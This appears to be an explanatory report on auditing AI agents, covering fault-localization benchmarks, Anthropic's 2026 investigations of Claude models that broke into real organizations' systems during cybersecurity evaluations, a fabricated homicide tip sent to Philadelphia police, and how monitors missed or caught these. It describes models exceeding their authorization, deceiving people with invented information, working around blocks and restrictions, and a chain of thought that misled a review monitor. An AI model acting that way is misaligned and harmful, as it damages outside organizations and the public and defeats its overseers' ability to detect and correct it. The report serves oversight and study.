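An auditor also can't tell much about purpose from low-level events. Opening a private key is suspicious during a bibliography check but normal when a user has asked the agent to log in to a server. ExecWeave's Linux tracer records that a process opened a file but not which bytes it read, so a file access followed by a network connection doesn't prove that the contents left the machine. The auditor still needs the user's request and the agent's trace to interpret the events.

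Matching becomes harder when agents work at the same time. Suppose two agents both start the testing program `pytest`. If ExecWeave records both processes, it links neither to a command, and the auditor has two unexplained sets of effects. If it misses the first agent's process, it may link the first agent's command to the second agent's process and attribute a deleted file to the wrong agent.

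## Finding the faulty step from a trace: fault-injection tests

An auditor with a complete and accurate trace may still have to read hundreds of spans without knowing which one went wrong. To test whether people or programs can find the fault, researchers take runs with a known fault, hide the answer and ask for a diagnosis. In some tests the fault arose naturally and experts labelled it afterwards, while in others the researchers caused it on purpose, which is called fault injection.

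### Detection, localization and attribution

A test can ask three questions about a run:

- **Detection:** did anything go wrong?
- **Step-level localization:** which step caused the failure?
- **Attribution:** which agent or component was responsible?

Finding the faulty step (localization) is harder than detecting that a run contains a fault, because detection is a yes-or-no decision and a 50-step run has 50 candidate steps. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) also points out that an agent can fail without any error message, and that an early bad decision may have no visible consequences until many steps later. Naming the responsible agent (attribution) is easier than localization. One agent usually takes several steps, so a program can pick the wrong step and still name the right agent. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026)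 therefore calls agent accuracy the coarser measure.

It is not always clear what the right answer is, either. Suppose the shop's agent misreads order 7731 as 7713, which is another customer's $480 order. The supervisor approves the refund, and the money goes to the wrong person. Researchers have used at least three definitions of the faulty step, and each gives a different answer here:

- *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) uses the first mistake, which is the lookup.
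- Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, use the earliest point at which failure becomes inevitable. A run counts as recoverable until whoever is responsible for catching the mistake misses it. If the supervisor was supposed to check the order number, the faulty step is the approval.
- Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, use the agent's first change to the database that puts the correct result out of reach, which is the refund.

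The choice also affects who gets the blame. The first and last definitions point to the agent, and the second points to the supervisor.

### Who&When, TRAIL and the best scores since

Two sets of traces from 2025 are the usual starting point. Who&When contains 184 failed runs by teams of agents, 126 from automatically generated systems and 58 from hand-crafted ones. People labelled the responsible agent and the decisive step in each run.

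*TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) collected 148 OpenTelemetry traces of agents doing web research or fixing software bugs. Experts marked 841 errors in them, an average of 5.7 per trace. A model has to find all of these errors, and the benchmark's joint score counts an answer only if both the span and the type of error are right. The best model at the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 11% overall. Three of the eight models tested couldn't process the bug-fixing traces at all because some were too long.

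Scores have risen a great deal since then:

| Test | Best original score | Later high score |
|---|---|---|
| Who&When, automatically generated systems (exact step) | 25.5% | 52% |
| Who&When, hand-crafted systems (exact step) | 8.8% | 28% |
| TRAIL, web research (span and error type) | 18% | 62% |
| TRAIL, bug fixing (span and error type) | 5% | 64% |

Madvil, Dym and colleagues (2026) report the later TRAIL scores in *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents*. They tested evaluation software made by their own company, Deepchecks. The software has GPT-5.4 judge each span separately, then combines the verdicts. When the same model read the whole trace at once, it scored 15% and 1%, so most of the gain came from judging the spans separately.

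Madvil and colleagues define the joint score as the share of reported errors that match an expert's label, so a program is not penalized for errors it fails to report. Because 575 of TRAIL's 1,987 spans contain an error, flagging spans at random would hit a faulty one about 29% of the time, compared with 82% and 86% for the Deepchecks software.

Newer general-purpose models are still far from reliable on Who&When. *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 identified the faulty step in 45% to 50% of the 126 runs from automatically generated systems. Long runs are harder. The method in *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) averaged 34% across seven datasets but 24% on software tasks with about 120 steps each. Training a model for the task helps, but it still identifies the faulty step less often than the faulty agent. *ASCon* (2026) reports 82% accuracy for the agent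 and 64% for the step.

### Injecting ten faults into five applications

Most of these tests concern an agent's own mistakes. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead tests faults in the software around the agents, including guardrail failures. Its five test applications, each with three to five agents, include a recruitment assistant and a tool that turns questions into database queries.

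1. The researchers ran each application on five inputs without a fault, and then on the same inputs with each of ten faults. This produced 25 clean runs and 250 faulty ones. Every agent used the same small model with randomness turned off.
2. An interceptor, which is software placed between an agent and whatever it calls, caused the fault. It could delay a reply by about 15 seconds, return an error, alter or enlarge a result, repeat a call, send work to the wrong tool or agent, or overrule a guardrail.
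3. The observability platform Langfuse recorded spans for agents, model calls, tool calls, handoffs and guardrail decisions, with their timing, status, inputs and outputs.
4. The interceptor wrote the type and location of the fault to a separate file. The researchers removed every sign of the injection from the trace and hid the folder names, which gave away the answer.
5. A program compared each faulty trace with the clean run of the same input to confirm that the fault had left its expected sign. A loop, for example, had to include at least three identical calls.

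The last check worked less well for slow handoffs because the time another agent takes already varies. In some of those runs, the delayed handoff took less time than the normal one.

Zhang and colleagues then gave the traces to five language models: four Qwen models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, and the much larger DeepSeek-v4-pro. Each model ranked the possible answers, including "no fault", and cited the spans it suspected. Half of the traces were longer than about 108,000 tokens, so the main test used a compact version with one line per span. Each line gave the span's name, status, duration and output size, the number of identical calls, and a short preview of the output.

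### Results by type of fault

The Qwen models' first answer was the right fault type in 14% to 19% of the faulty runs, and DeepSeek's was right in 25%. Random guessing would score 9%. DeepSeek identified the right component in 31% of the runs where one applied, and both the component and the type in 22%.

The table shows how many of 25 runs had the right fault among the model's top three answers:

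| Fault | Sign in the trace | Qwen3-14B | DeepSeek-v4-pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool fails | Error status | 25 | 24 |
| Handoff times out | Timeout error | 20 | 23 |
| Handoff is slow | Long span | 13 | 7 |
| Tool is slow | About 15 extra seconds | 9 | 11 |
| Agent repeats a call | Three or more identical calls | 6 | 2 |
| Call goes to the wrong tool | Result doesn't fit the request | 5 | 3 |
| Task goes to the wrong agent | Unexpected recipient | 3 | 10 |
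| Tool's output is corrupted | Altered content | 5 | 4 |
| Response is far too long | Unusually large output | 1 | 0 |
| Guardrail is bypassed | "Pass" for a forbidden request | 1 | 1 |
| No fault | None | 24 | 22 |

The models did well when the trace contained an explicit error but badly on loops, even though the compact version printed the number of identical calls. A fixed rule might well detect loops better, but Zhang and colleagues did not test one. It would need some care to avoid false alarms, since one of their traces contains 1,591 identical calls that the agent framework made only to check for new events.

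The bypassed guardrail is the fault that matters most to an auditor, but the models usually classified those runs as normal. The guardrail's span records "pass", as it would after a legitimate approval. In the shop, the span reads `refund_limit: pass`, and the error is visible only when someone compares the $480 refund in the tool call with the $200 limit in the rule.

Zhang and colleagues also gave some models the clean run of the same input to compare with the faulty one. With the clean run, Qwen3-14B caught 55 percentage points more of the oversized responses and 35 points more of the slow tools, but no more of the bypassed guardrails. The researchers attribute this to the clean run also containing a "pass" when the request is harmless. That explanation is hard to reconcile with their requirement that every bypass involve a request that breaks the policy. If some of the requests were harmless,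 bypassing the guardrail changed nothing in those runs, and no detector could have found it.

The diagnoses were also unstable. On a second run, DeepSeek's first answer about which step was faulty changed for 48% of the traces, although its overall accuracy barely changed.

### What happens when parts of the trace are missing

To measure which trace fields a diagnosis depends on, Chen and colleagues recorded 220 failed runs from three agent systems in full, then withheld parts of the traces from the model that had to find the fault. "Inputs" are everything an agent read before it acted, and "metadata" covers the agents' configuration and the design of the system.

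| What the model received | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Full trace | 62% | 28% |
| No metadata | 55% | 21% |
| No inputs | 54% | 18% |
| Neither | 51% | 16% |

Without the inputs and metadata, the model would find the right step in about 35 of the 220 runs instead of 62. The inputs matter more than the metadata, especially for finding the step. An agent that repeats a false figure may have invented it or read it in another agent's message, and its output looks the same in both cases. OpenTelemetry's default settings leave out the model's inputs, the field that helped most in this test.

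Who&When has the same gap, since it records what agents wrote but not everything they read. Chen and colleagues estimate that developers cannot reliably attribute at least 21% of its failures from those records. Some of the low scores on Who&When therefore reflect incomplete records as well as weak methods.

On the injected faults, by contrast, DeepSeek did about as well with the compact traces (25%) as with the full text (22%), at roughly a ninth of the cost. Timing, status and size can be enough to recognize a broken tool, but recognizing a mistake in reasoning usually requires the text.

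Even with full traces, most faulty steps were not found. In one of the three systems, accuracy was 8% when the fault lay in the first third of the run and 52% when it lay in the last third. A second, more elaborate method had an accuracy of 30%, which rose only to 33% when it could rerun the agents from a suspected step. Most of these tests gave the model the correct answer to the original task. When the second method did not have that answer, which is closer to an auditor's position, its accuracy fell from 30% to 26%.

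### Evidence before, during and after a run

Zhao and colleagues compared what an auditor can learn at three times:

| Time | Question | Simple method | Best reported model or method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | Which of the agent's permissions are unnecessary? | 0.60 for flagging all of them | 0.70 for a model judge |
| During, after a quarter of a coding run | Will the run fail? | 0.79 from the run's size alone | No clear improvement from adding the links between steps |
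| After | Which step was decisive? | 12% for a random guess | 45% for GPT-5.5 |

The first row combines precision and recall as the Ask-F1 score does. The second row gives the chance that a failing run gets a higher risk score than a successful one, and a value of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The rows come from different data, so they don't show that evidence improves steadily over a run.

The live-monitoring result is also less useful than it looks, because failed coding runs in this dataset tended to be short, and the length of a run's first quarter reveals the length of the whole run. A real monitor wouldn't know when a quarter of the run had passed. On simulated customer service, which is closer to the shop, no method reached 0.70 even with the finished trace.

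*AgentAudit* (Nag, Sachita and colleagues, 2026), which is not the Agent Audit code scanner, works only after the run. Its ten modules read only the trace, and each scores one aspect, such as the plan, the choice of tools, or whether the final answer matches what the tools returned. Another module uses the ten scores to identify the stage that failed and can list several causes. For the misread order number, it might list the lookup's arguments as the cause.

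Unlike an ordinary trace, though, these traces include the correct values from the simulated environment, and the benchmark also supplies the expected tools and arguments. The shop's trace would have no field recording that the order should have been 7731. Nag and colleagues used the modules to rank five models on nine tasks, which doesn't measure how often the software correctly identifies the faulty stage.

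### Disagreement over the decisive step

A program can score well on some of these tests without reading the trace. Naagarajan and Streif tried a rule that always names the last step as the faulty one. On three sets of simulated airline and retail runs, it was right 67%, 88% and 96% of the time, better than every method they tested there. In most of these failures, the agent gave up although no action had made success impossible, so the convention was to label the step where it stopped. In a larger set of 596 failures, replaying the runs confirmed a decisive step in only 66 (11%).

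Some of the model judges' apparent errors were disagreements about this convention. When Naagarajan and Streif explained the convention to one judge, its accuracy on one agent's airline runs rose from 41% to 85%. They recommend reporting how far a method beats the best rule that uses only a step's position. On Who&When's automatically generated systems, always naming the first step is right 16% of the time, so a score of 52% reflects skill.

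Experts also disagree about which agent and step are at fault. In Chen and colleagues' study, they first labelled the runs independently, then settled uncertain cases by discussion. Their initial agreement was 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Many runs also contain several errors, as Naagarajan and Streif found in 81% of 143 TRAIL traces. If a test accepts only one step, a program can point to a genuine error and still get no credit.

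### Are injected faults easier to find?

Injecting faults avoids arguments about the label, because the researchers know what they changed. It also makes large tests practical. *Who&When Pro*, a 2026 successor to Who&When, contains 12,326 failures, each created by exactly replaying the start of a successful run and then injecting a fault.

Injecting a fault can leave side effects that reveal its location without any need to recognize the fault itself. Zhao and colleagues planted faults in real coding runs by changing the recorded links between steps. A check that looked only for a side effect of the editing identified the altered links perfectly, so the researchers did not count the results as evidence about auditing. Their second version removed that side effect but has not yet passed all their validity tests, which include having people confirm that the faults are real.

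Scores on injected faults can also reach a ceiling early. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) left out the single-agent runs in *Who&When Pro* because programs already solve nearly all of them. Leading models miss about half of the natural failures in *Who&When*, but those runs involve several agents, which may make them harder. Zhang and colleagues' faults were injected and still hard to find. Difficulty depends on the particular fault, so a score on slow tools and corrupted replies can't predict how well a program would find a misread order number.

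Injected faults may still be useful for training. *AgenTracer* describes an 8-billion-parameter model trained on replayed and deliberately damaged runs. The model beat Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet by up to 18% on Who&When's natural failures. For testing, the traces in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* are a better guide to real work. They include 885 natural failures from long runs, and people verified the first mistake in each.

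### When a model is the judge

A model that judges traces can make errors that lean consistently in one direction. One judge in Naagarajan and Streif's study labeled 99% of runs as failures. *Verifying the Verifiers* found that weaker models tended to attribute the agent's mistakes to a defect in the task. The best judge in that study could run code and tests. Its agreement with people was 0.83, compared with 0.93 between people. In the *AgentAudit* study, one model scored every trace, including its own.

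As with auto mode's blocks, most of a monitor's alerts can be mistaken when real failures are rare. If 1% of runs failed and Naagarajan and Streif's monitor were set to flag 10% of good runs, only 6% of its alerts would be correct. They suggest using such a monitor to decide which runs people should review first. Their best single signal came from the agent's internal activations, the values the model computes as it runs, which ordinary traces don't contain.

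A reviewer also needs a quick way to check each diagnosis. *EAIR* (Ma, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) requires its auditing model to cite the steps behind every finding. A program checks that those steps exist, and a separate assessment checks that they support the conclusion. If the evidence is insufficient, the finding remains only a lead. For the misdirected refund, the model would have to cite the customer's message with order 7731 and the lookup of order 7713, and a person could compare the two in seconds.

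## Searching old transcripts: Anthropic's reviews of July to October 2026

In the fault-finding tests, a program received a run known to have failed. In July 2026, Anthropic instead had to find out whether any of its stored transcripts contained a serious incident.

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models broke out of an isolated test environment and reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform for AI models and datasets. Anthropic decided to check whether Claude had done anything similar in its cybersecurity evaluations. Many of these are capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model has to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of text, the flag. Anthropic runs them without the safeguards it uses on its public models to measure what the model can do.

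### Three incidents in 141,006 runs

The review began on 23 July and covered 141,006 runs, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). By the next day Anthropic had found three incidents in which Claude gained unauthorized access to a real organization's systems. It notified the organizations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July. Neither of the two organizations it had reached by then had noticed anything.

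A misconfiguration in the test environments, which an outside company called Irregular had built, left Claude with internet access even though the prompts said it had none. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew the connection was open. The prompts also set no limits on where Claude could look for the flag.

The table includes a fourth incident, which Anthropic found in August:

| Model | Runs | What happened | How it ended |
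|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | It attacked a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional one, and downloaded and changed user data | In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, the company's system stopped responding |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | It published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 outside systems and gave it access to a security company's database | The session timed out |
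| An internal research model | 1 | Its target shut down, and it got into an unrelated company's system while looking for another | It recognized a real company and stopped |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | It made its own target unreachable, then got into an outside organization's machine | It used up its token budget |

Before July, Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations live. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) acknowledges that for the rest, the company generally ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. The first three incidents involved six of the 141,006 runs. A random 1% sample would have had about a 6% chance of including at least one of the six, and a 10% sample would have missed them all about half the time.

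### The set that the first search missed

In August, Anthropic was assembling transcripts for METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, when it found a set of runs with internet access that the July search had missed. One of these runs, from January, contained the fourth incident.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) attributes the gap to haste and the volume of material. The company wanted to disclose quickly, so it relied on an "agentic search", in which an AI agent searches the transcripts. The assessment does not explain why the search missed this set.

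The way Anthropic defined the search probably made such a gap more likely. Anthropic set out to cover the runs in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. But the incidents happened because Anthropic was wrong about which runs were connected, so a list based on its beliefs could easily leave out relevant runs. The shop would have the same problem if it looked for unapproved refunds only among those its software had marked "approval required", because it would miss any that the software had wrongly marked as exempt.

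The figure of 141,006 was an exact count of the runs Anthropic had searched, not of all the runs with a connection. The error was discovered only because staff compiled a second list for another purpose.

The fourth incident also involved a failed escalation. The model tried to abort the exercise because it had made the exercise impossible. The command failed because of a fault in Anthropic's harness, and the model tried to give up seven more times. An auditor could have found this run by searching for abort commands followed by more tool calls, without judging whether any target was real.

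A later experiment suggests that a working way to end the task could have prevented some of the harm. Anthropic took the research model's transcript, added an instruction that it could end a broken task without penalty, and ran the model again from the point where its target had shut down. The model gave up within four turns every time. When Anthropic restarted it from a later point, where it was already reasoning about whether the internet was real, it gave up within ten turns only 40% of the time.

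### 481 million transcripts in two stages

After the fourth incident, Anthropic widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. They included everything from its Frontier Red Team, many evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity, training environments and the logs of subagents. The search had two stages:

1. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses and web addresses. It flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9%.
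2. Claude reviewed the flagged transcripts.

The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity. People could not have done the second stage, because a single reader spending one minute on each of the 9.2 million transcripts would need about 77 working years. A minute is also far too short to review a run with 2,000 actions.

An incident had to get through several steps to appear in the results, and each step can lose some:

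| Step | What it could miss |
|---|---|
| Collecting the transcripts | A run that was not among the 481 million |
| First scan | A run in which a program contacted a server but its address never appeared in the text |
| Review by Claude | Real harm that Claude mistook for part of the exercise |
| Reporting | Anything less severe than the four known incidents |

The losses at each stage compound. If the collection contained 95% of all incidents, the first scan flagged 95% of those, and Claude recognized 90% of the flagged incidents, the search would find 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.90 = 81% of all incidents and miss about one in five.

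Finding all four known incidents again is a useful but weak check on the search. A search that missed half of all incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time (0.5⁴). The four were also alike, since they all came from exercises built by the same partner, and Anthropic knew about them when it ran the search. Finding them is therefore little evidence that the search would catch other kinds of incidents.

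Checking a random sample of the other 472 million transcripts would not help much either. If people read 3,000 and found nothing, they could be fairly confident that fewer than 1 in 1,000 contained an incident, but there could still be up to about 470,000 transcripts with incidents. A better test would be to plant altered copies of the known incidents, some with no web addresses and some with persuasive reasoning by the model, and count how many each stage catches.

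Outsiders can sometimes find evidence without access to the transcripts. In September, the journalist Hakan's *Edition 14* (2026) described an online group that looks for traces of AI agents on the public internet. Apparently about a month earlier, one member had correctly identified the package that Mythos 5 uploaded, which Anthropic's July account had not named. This method works only for actions that leave public traces.

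### What the models said they believed

The transcripts Anthropic found were open to interpretation. Its July account relied heavily on the chain of thought. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, and Anthropic reported that the model believed this. News reports repeated the claim. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), for example, described Mythos 5 as "believing it was part of a simulation". Anthropic concluded that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment, meaning how well their behavior matches what their makers intend.

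In September, Anthropic withdrew that reading and wrote that it should not have made such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed". By then its researchers had tested the stated reasons in several ways.

In one test, Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each tool result from the incident on its own and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79% of the results to be real. During the incident, the model had clearly labelled the evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions. It could recognize signs that a system was real, but it interpreted them differently once it was pursuing its plan.

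In another test, the researchers went back to the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to uploading the package, edited the preceding text and let the model continue many times. When they added signs that the internet was real, the share of runs in which the model acknowledged that it might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went ahead stayed at about 45%. If the model had been acting only because it thought nothing was real, those signs should have made it more cautious.

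However, they did not show that Mythos 5 was lying. When the researchers added a line explicitly stating that the host was on the public internet, the model never uploaded the package by its original route, although in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated place to upload it. Its belief about the host therefore seems to have affected its behavior once no doubt remained. Anthropic found no evidence that the model was aware of misleading anyone, and calls the problem "biased reasoning" combined with recklessness.

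The same method gave a different explanation for Opus 4.7, which had written in its reasoning that the company was real:

| Change to the transcript | Runs in which Opus 4.7 engaged the real company's system |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| A record showing that the business was years old | 67% |
| A notice on the system that access was not permitted | 23% |
| An instruction from the operator not to access it | 0% |

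More evidence that the company was real made almost no difference, but evidence about permission did. When the researchers asked Opus 4.7 whether it was authorized, it answered yes 75% of the time. When they then asked who had given the authorization and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model conceded every time that it was not authorized to act on such a system. An approval prompt could include the same question, since a claim of permission is easier to check when the agent has to name its source.

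In July, Anthropic had found it encouraging that the research model, the most recent of the three, recognized a real company and stopped on its own. But when researchers reran the model from that moment, it backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of runs. It might have stopped later in the other runs, but the original outcome may have been lucky. A transcript records only one run, so it can show that harm occurred but not how likely the agent is to cause it again.

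Written limits also became less effective within a few turns. A reminder of which systems were in scope stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of reruns when it was the last thing the model read, but in only 40% when the model had taken three more turns since the reminder. Operators should therefore expect an instruction given at the start of a 30-hour run to weaken.

These experiments have their own limits. The edited transcripts already contained the earlier bad behavior, which may have encouraged more of it, and another Claude model invented some of the tool results. Models also did most of the grading. Anthropic's researchers say they still trust the chain of thought and the answers to follow-up questions more than the reruns, because they have more experience interpreting the first two. They also looked for hidden doubts in the models' internal activations, but consider those results inconclusive.

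The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* blames the evaluation supply chain rather than four separate model failures. The open connection made every incident possible, but it doesn't explain why models behaved so differently in the same position. When Anthropic gave several models the Mythos 5 transcript up to the point of decision, Mythos 5 declined to proceed on the next turn about 23% of the time, while Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 always declined.

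### Which monitors would have caught the incidents

Anthropic also replayed the first three incidents to its monitors. A replay shows which recorded actions a monitor would have flagged, but not what the agent would have done after being blocked.

| Monitor | Opus 4.7 | Mythos 5 | Research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New live blocking monitors | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| Cybersecurity classifiers | More than 40% of turns flagged | More than 40% of turns flagged | More than 40% of turns flagged |
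| Auto mode | 55% of actions blocked | 66% of actions blocked | 7% of actions blocked |
| Later review, with the chain of thought | About 50% of actions flagged | About 1% of actions flagged | Caught, but probably only because the model described the harm |
| Later review, without the chain of thought | Not reported | About 50% of actions flagged | Nothing flagged |

Anthropic built the live monitors in August to detect unexpected internet access and attempts to probe or escape a test environment. If a monitor flags an action, it blocks the call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person, so it is both a guardrail and an escalation trigger. Anthropic reports that the monitors catch this behavior reliably but gives no rates. Because Anthropic designed them after studying the incidents, the replay cannot show how well they would handle a new kind of incident.

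The cybersecurity classifiers prevent customers from using Claude for attacks. They flagged each run within the first 7,000 tokens, apparently because the instructions described a hacking task. They would have stopped all three incidents, but they would also have stopped the exercises, so Anthropic doesn't use them in these evaluations.

Anthropic judges that auto mode would have stopped two of the three incidents. It did badly on the research model's run, possibly because it is instructed to allow legitimate capture-the-flag work and the run looked like an ordinary exercise. In the few reruns Anthropic made, Mythos 5 often tried to get around the blocks, though only with simple changes. Anthropic adds that repeated blocks would bring up a prompt for the user, who would probably notice what was happening, but this safeguard would not work in an unattended evaluation.

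The monitor for later review is the most relevant to searching old transcripts. A model reads the finished run, and a second stage filters what the model flags. The monitor missed the Mythos 5 incident when it was given the agent's chain of thought, because that reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the share of flagged actions rose from about 1% to about 50%.

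Removing the reasoning had the opposite effect for the research model's run, which the monitor flagged only when it could read the reasoning in which the model recognized the harm. The tool calls and results alone did not make clear that the systems belonged to anyone outside the exercise.

An operator could run two reviews, one with the chain of thought and one without, and follow up on anything that either flags. Together they would have caught all three incidents. They would also raise more false alarms, and Anthropic doesn't give a false-positive rate for either version. The second stage of the search of 481 million transcripts also relied on Claude, so if that reviewer read the agents' reasoning, a persuasive argument could have misled it in the same way.

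### The false tip to Philadelphia police

On 18 July, five days before the first search began, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a made-up tip about an unsolved homicide to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic did not discover the tip until 28 September. It disclosed the case on 9 October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), along with others in which Claude exploited a basic software flaw, got around a restriction on data, or used link-shortening services to evade a tool's limits.

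Claude's task was to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page described an unsolved murder and had a form for tips. Claude wrote that it might have information and that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, but the website contained no description of a suspect.

The rules for the test did not prohibit this. They barred Claude from logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), which quotes Anthropic's admission that "the instructions did not rule out form submissions". Deciding whether a false police report is destructive takes judgment. A fixed check could have held every form for approval or kept the agent from sending anything to a real website.

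No check stopped the submission, and no alert reached a person. The live monitors did not exist yet, and they might not have helped, because they screen for escapes and unexpected internet access. This agent was supposed to be on the internet and was filling in an ordinary form.

Anthropic attributes most of the cases in its October report to "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't complete a task. The tip doesn't fit that description well, because nothing was blocking Claude and it may have understood its task to be submitting the form.

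The police website's filter limited the damage by marking the tip as spam, and nobody forwarded it to investigators. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police learned of the tip only when Anthropic contacted them, and then found it in the website's records. Those records confirmed both the submission and what happened to it.

The department called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". It acknowledged that its own safeguards had limited the impact, but objected that an AI system had presented invented information as coming from someone with knowledge of a homicide. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026), Anthropic shut down the testing process responsible and added a validation step for future tests. It also turned off Claude's internet access in all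 internal testing until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behavior, and it is changing Claude's training.

Anthropic considers the October cases much less serious than the four intrusions and says they had minimal real-world impact. This is consistent with its account of the September search, in which it said only that it had found nothing else as severe. But a company that reports a search this way should also publish any less severe cases it found, or at least how many there were. A false statement to the police may matter a great deal to the people who receive it, even if it ranks low on a scale designed for cyberattacks.

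### How long discovery took

In all of these cases, the delay between the act and its discovery lasted weeks or months:

| Incident | Act | Discovery | Time to discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early Opus 4.6 | January 2026 | August 2026 | About 7 months |
| Earliest of the first three incidents | April 2026 | 24 July 2026 | About 3 months |
| False tip | 18 July 2026 | 28 September 2026 | 72 days |

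Most of the delay came before Anthropic discovered the incidents. It notified the organizations in the first three incidents three days after finding them. It took nine days to notify the Philadelphia police, which brought the total delay to 81 days.

The formal measure of detection delay in *Auditable Agents* would understate the delay in these cases, because the transcripts contained the relevant actions almost from the start. Nobody had looked at them, or no monitor had recognized what they contained. An operator should therefore also measure how long it takes a person to learn of an incident.

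Faster discovery would have helped most during the intrusions. Each run lasted about 10 to 34 hours, so even an alert that arrived an hour late could have left time to intervene. Such an alert could not have stopped the false tip, which took only a moment to send, like the shop's refund.

Anthropic now asks outside evaluators to monitor runs continuously, give the monitor the scope of the exercise, and end any run that exceeds that scope. It also asks them to confirm before each evaluation that the environment is sealed. Evaluators are asked to state limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims that may be false.

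### METR's review and its separate investigation

Anthropic carried out the searches, the reruns and the monitor replay itself. It has released the Mythos 5 transcript so that outsiders can check its analysis, but in July it withheld the other transcripts to protect the organizations affected. Outside scrutiny therefore depends largely on METR.

The first is a review of Anthropic's August risk report, in which the company argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes a detailed appendix on how the company monitors its own use of agents. The company's system for reviewing runs later sends about 50 a week to human researchers. Earlier in the year, a METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat that system and found several new weaknesses, only some of which Anthropic had fixed by August.

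Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's verdict on 20 October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

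That last point is a reason for caution about the monitor replay, which is public evidence of the same kind. However, Jurkovic and colleagues describe the review as relatively lightweight and based only on the internal version of the risk report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the review or redacted any part of it. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR changed none of its own conclusions.

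METR's access has since widened. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR staff would be able to use its internal tools and systems almost as freely as its own risk team, and that it would have no right to veto the risk analysis they publish, according to the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026). The three reviewers started work before this arrangement and did not have that access.

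METR's other role is to investigate the four incidents. Under an agreement that Anthropic announced on 9 September, METR can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and interview employees, who may share confidential information. That should let it check whether the searches left out any other sets of runs. The agreement initially lasts eight weeks and both sides can extend it. METR does not appear to have published any findings from this investigation by early December 2026.

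The incidents also don't include everything Claude did during tests that summer. On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions on the internet during tests in which the institute had deliberately given it internet access. Anthropic left that case out of its September assessment and examined it separately. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Anthropic later judged the behavior severe because the model had used fake identities to submit malicious code on GitHub, a code-sharing website.

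## What must be recorded by law: the EU AI Act

The AI Act, which the European Union adopted in 2024, will soon require companies that sell or use "high-risk" AI systems in the EU to keep records. These systems will have to log events automatically, and companies will have to keep the logs for a minimum period. The Act also requires a design that lets people oversee the system and stop it.

These duties apply to fewer agents than one might expect, and the Act leaves most of the log's contents to the companies.

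### Which agents count as high-risk

Annex I of the Act lists EU product laws, such as those for medical devices. An AI system is high-risk if it is such a product, or a safety component of one, and the product needs an assessment by an outside body. Annex III lists sensitive uses, including hiring, exam monitoring, the administration of justice and remote biometric identification (recognizing people at a distance, for example from camera footage).

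Neither annex covers a shop's refund agent or an ordinary coding assistant, so the logging duties would not apply to most of the agents discussed so far. They would apply to an agent that screens job applicants, because Annex III, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, includes systems intended "to analyse and filter job applications, and to evaluate candidates". The European Commission's guidance page *Employment* gives automated job matching and ranking as an example.

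Article 6(3) exempts some Annex III systems, for instance those that perform only a narrow procedural task. A screening agent is unlikely to qualify:

- In one example from the European Commission, a system that matches candidates to vacancies cannot use the exemption, because its recommendations directly affect which candidates employers see.
- A system that profiles people is always high-risk, according to AKOS's *High risk AI systems*, a guide from the Slovenian communications regulator.
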